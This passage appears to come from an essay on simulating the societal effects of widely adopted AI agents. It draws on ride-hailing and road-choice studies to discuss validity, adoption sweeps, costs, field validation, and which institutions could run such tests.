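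In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that no valid society of AI agents exists yet, meaning a large population of independent agents that pursue their own or their users' interests, interact over time and follow shared rules. They point out that one simulation had 10,000 agents but gave them cooperative goals, while most simulations of competing agents have been small. They want researchers to be able to adjust features such as autonomy and governance one at a time.

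In one of their examples, the agents of well-resourced users keep taking a platform's scarce appointment slots. The platform could respond with caps or priority queues, but only if someone had noticed the pattern. A developer can find this kind of problem without simulating a full artificial society. The 500 drivers' agents formed no relationships and had no memory beyond a short history in their prompts, but the simulation showed who gained and who lost.

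### Whether simulated people behave like people

The most serious objection to these tests is that the simulated people may not behave like real people. In road experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, the average journey took 61.9 minutes in groups of ten people and ten GPT agents, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. If the researchers had replaced the people with ten more GPT agents, they would have predicted 96 minutes and warned of a severe jam at 50% adoption, when the real groups had none.

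A simulation can also overstate an agent's benefit if it makes the drivers without the agent too passive. Wang and Fielbaum assume that non-users accept every ride and every paid move, and wait in a quiet zone until the company tells them to leave. They chose obedient drivers partly because companies usually design their policies for such drivers, and partly because a validated model of how real drivers act on disclosed rules is hard to obtain. But real drivers turn down offers and look for busier streets. If they already do some of what the agent does, the agent's simulated gain of $90 a day at 20% adoption is probably too high.

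Evaluators can reduce this problem without a perfect model of people. They could run the ride-hailing test three times, with obedient drivers, drivers who keep to their habits, and drivers who search for passengers almost as well as the agent. If other drivers lose money in all three versions, the choice of driver model matters little. If the result changes, the evaluator knows which behaviour to study in real drivers. Small experiments can also help. Ezaki and colleagues needed only 240 people to fill 24 mixed groups.

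Users can also differ from their simulated versions. Every AI driver in the Manhattan simulation had the same goal and used the same model. Real drivers might tell their agents to avoid the airport or to get them home by six, which would spread out their choices. An evaluator who gives every agent the same instructions may therefore overstate crowding. To find out by how much, she could repeat the test with instructions written by a varied sample of users.

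### Changing rules, rival agents and cost

Institutions adapt, so a harm found in a simulation may never occur. This is a good reason to simulate several sets of rules. Wang and Fielbaum's results suggest that the company might switch from the reactive policy to the anticipatory one because of the difference in profit. When it disclosed its rules to an all-AI fleet, its profit fell by 3.7% under the reactive policy and hardly changed under the anticipatory one, which left profit 6.1% higher under the anticipatory policy.

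That switch would end the zero-sum contest between drivers, but it wouldn't necessarily raise their earnings. If every driver used an agent and the rules were disclosed, the company would serve slightly fewer passengers after switching, and drivers would earn 2.6% less. An institution adapts to protect its own interests, which may differ from those of its users. The evaluator should therefore simulate the institution's likely response instead of assuming that this response will solve the problem.

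A developer also can't know how many people will use its rivals' agents. Suppose three companies each supply agents to 10% of the drivers in the 4,000-driver network. Each company could test its agent at its own expected share and find an improvement, but their combined share of 30% exceeds the 25% at which the average journey starts to get longer.

An adoption sweep partly solves this because it doesn't require a forecast. It shows what happens at every total share, and the developer can report the share at which the average outcome starts to worsen. Someone who can see all the traffic, such as a city or a platform, can then watch for that point. The test still needs agents that behave like rivals' products, but a developer can run many of those products through the same paid services other customers use.

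These tests can be fairly cheap. Wang and Fielbaum paid $0.23 per 1,000 decisions by Jev in Manhattan. Each day, a driver answered about 62 ride requests and perhaps ten offers of paid moves, and chose whether to stay or move at most 80 times. At that rate, simulating a day with 500 AI drivers would cost at most about $17. An evaluator could test 11 adoption shares at five capacity ratios, repeat each combination ten times, and spend less than $10,000 on the model.

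Stronger models cost far more. In the small city, Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 11 times as much per decision as Jev, which would bring the full sweep to roughly $100,000. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Haiku for the same amount of text, according to the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With Fable, the sweep would cost about $8 million, but a single simulated day would cost around $15,000. A developer could use a cheap model to find conditions that look dangerous, then run the actual product under a few of them. It should also run the product under some conditions that look safe, because the cheap model may behave differently from the product.

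### Checking a simulation against field data

Wang and Fielbaum used ride requests from real taxi records but did not compare their simulated drivers' behaviour or earnings with those of a real fleet. Their dollar figures are therefore better evidence that the verdict can change with the policy than of what drivers would earn.

To make such forecasts credible, an evaluator could first check that the simulation reproduces ordinary conditions from before the agent's release, such as waiting times at different hours. She would then publish its predictions for regions where different shares of people use the agent, and compare them with the results of a staged release. Publishing the predictions before the results are known matters because someone can adjust a model with many settings to fit almost any result afterwards.

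The comparison has to include non-users in regions with and without the agent, because a simulation can predict the gap between users and non-users perfectly and still be wrong about the total effect. In Cabannes's example of 100 drivers, the gap was the same in two cases, but universal use shortened journeys in one and lengthened them in the other.

Researchers could test these simulations against older field experiments. In the Danish trial of online job advice, for example, the benefit disappeared where most jobseekers received it. Researchers could give simulated jobseekers the same kind of advice, vary the share who receive it, and see whether the benefit disappears at about the same point. A simulation that failed this test would be a poor guide to what happens when everyone has a job-search agent. Agents that write and send applications would need a new check even if the simulation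 passed, because the Danish advice did neither.

Even a well-checked simulation makes less certain predictions at adoption shares that nobody has observed. If field data cover shares up to 40%, the prediction for 100% depends on the model's assumptions about how people, prices and queues behave beyond that point. The evaluator can update the prediction as adoption grows, and slow the release if non-users do worse than the simulation predicted.

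### Who could run the test

The organisation that runs the resource usually has the best data. A ride-hailing company knows where its drivers wait, which offers they turn down and which passengers it loses. It also has a reason to simulate agents, since they could change which policy is most profitable. But it has less reason to publish what happens to drivers. In the simulation, the company gained from AI drivers under both policies, even though other drivers lost money under one of them.

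The developer has the agent but rarely the data, and it has even less incentive to run these tests. People buy an agent for what it does for them, so a finding that universal use brings no overall gain wouldn't make it less attractive to any one customer. A developer that held back its agent for this reason would lose sales to rivals whose agents caused the same congestion.

Courts and benefits offices have waiting-time records and a strong incentive to run these simulations, because extra requests burden them directly. They could use the risk matrix for government services to decide which services to simulate first. Many would need outside help with the modelling, and they can't require a foreign developer to provide an unreleased agent.

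Drivers' groups and independent researchers may find these tests easier to run once companies have to explain their rules. They could give the published text to an agent, as Wang and Fielbaum did with text they had written to the directive's standard. But such text names the main factors in a decision without giving formulas, so an agent can act on it but an outsider can't use it to reproduce how the company would respond.

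A joint test would fit these interests better. The developer would provide early access to the agent, the platform or public office would provide its records and allocation rules, and an independent body would run the simulation and publish the results for each group. The UK AI Security Institute already tests companies' models and could be that body, though it would need data about roads, job markets or public offices that it doesn't need to test one model's behaviour.
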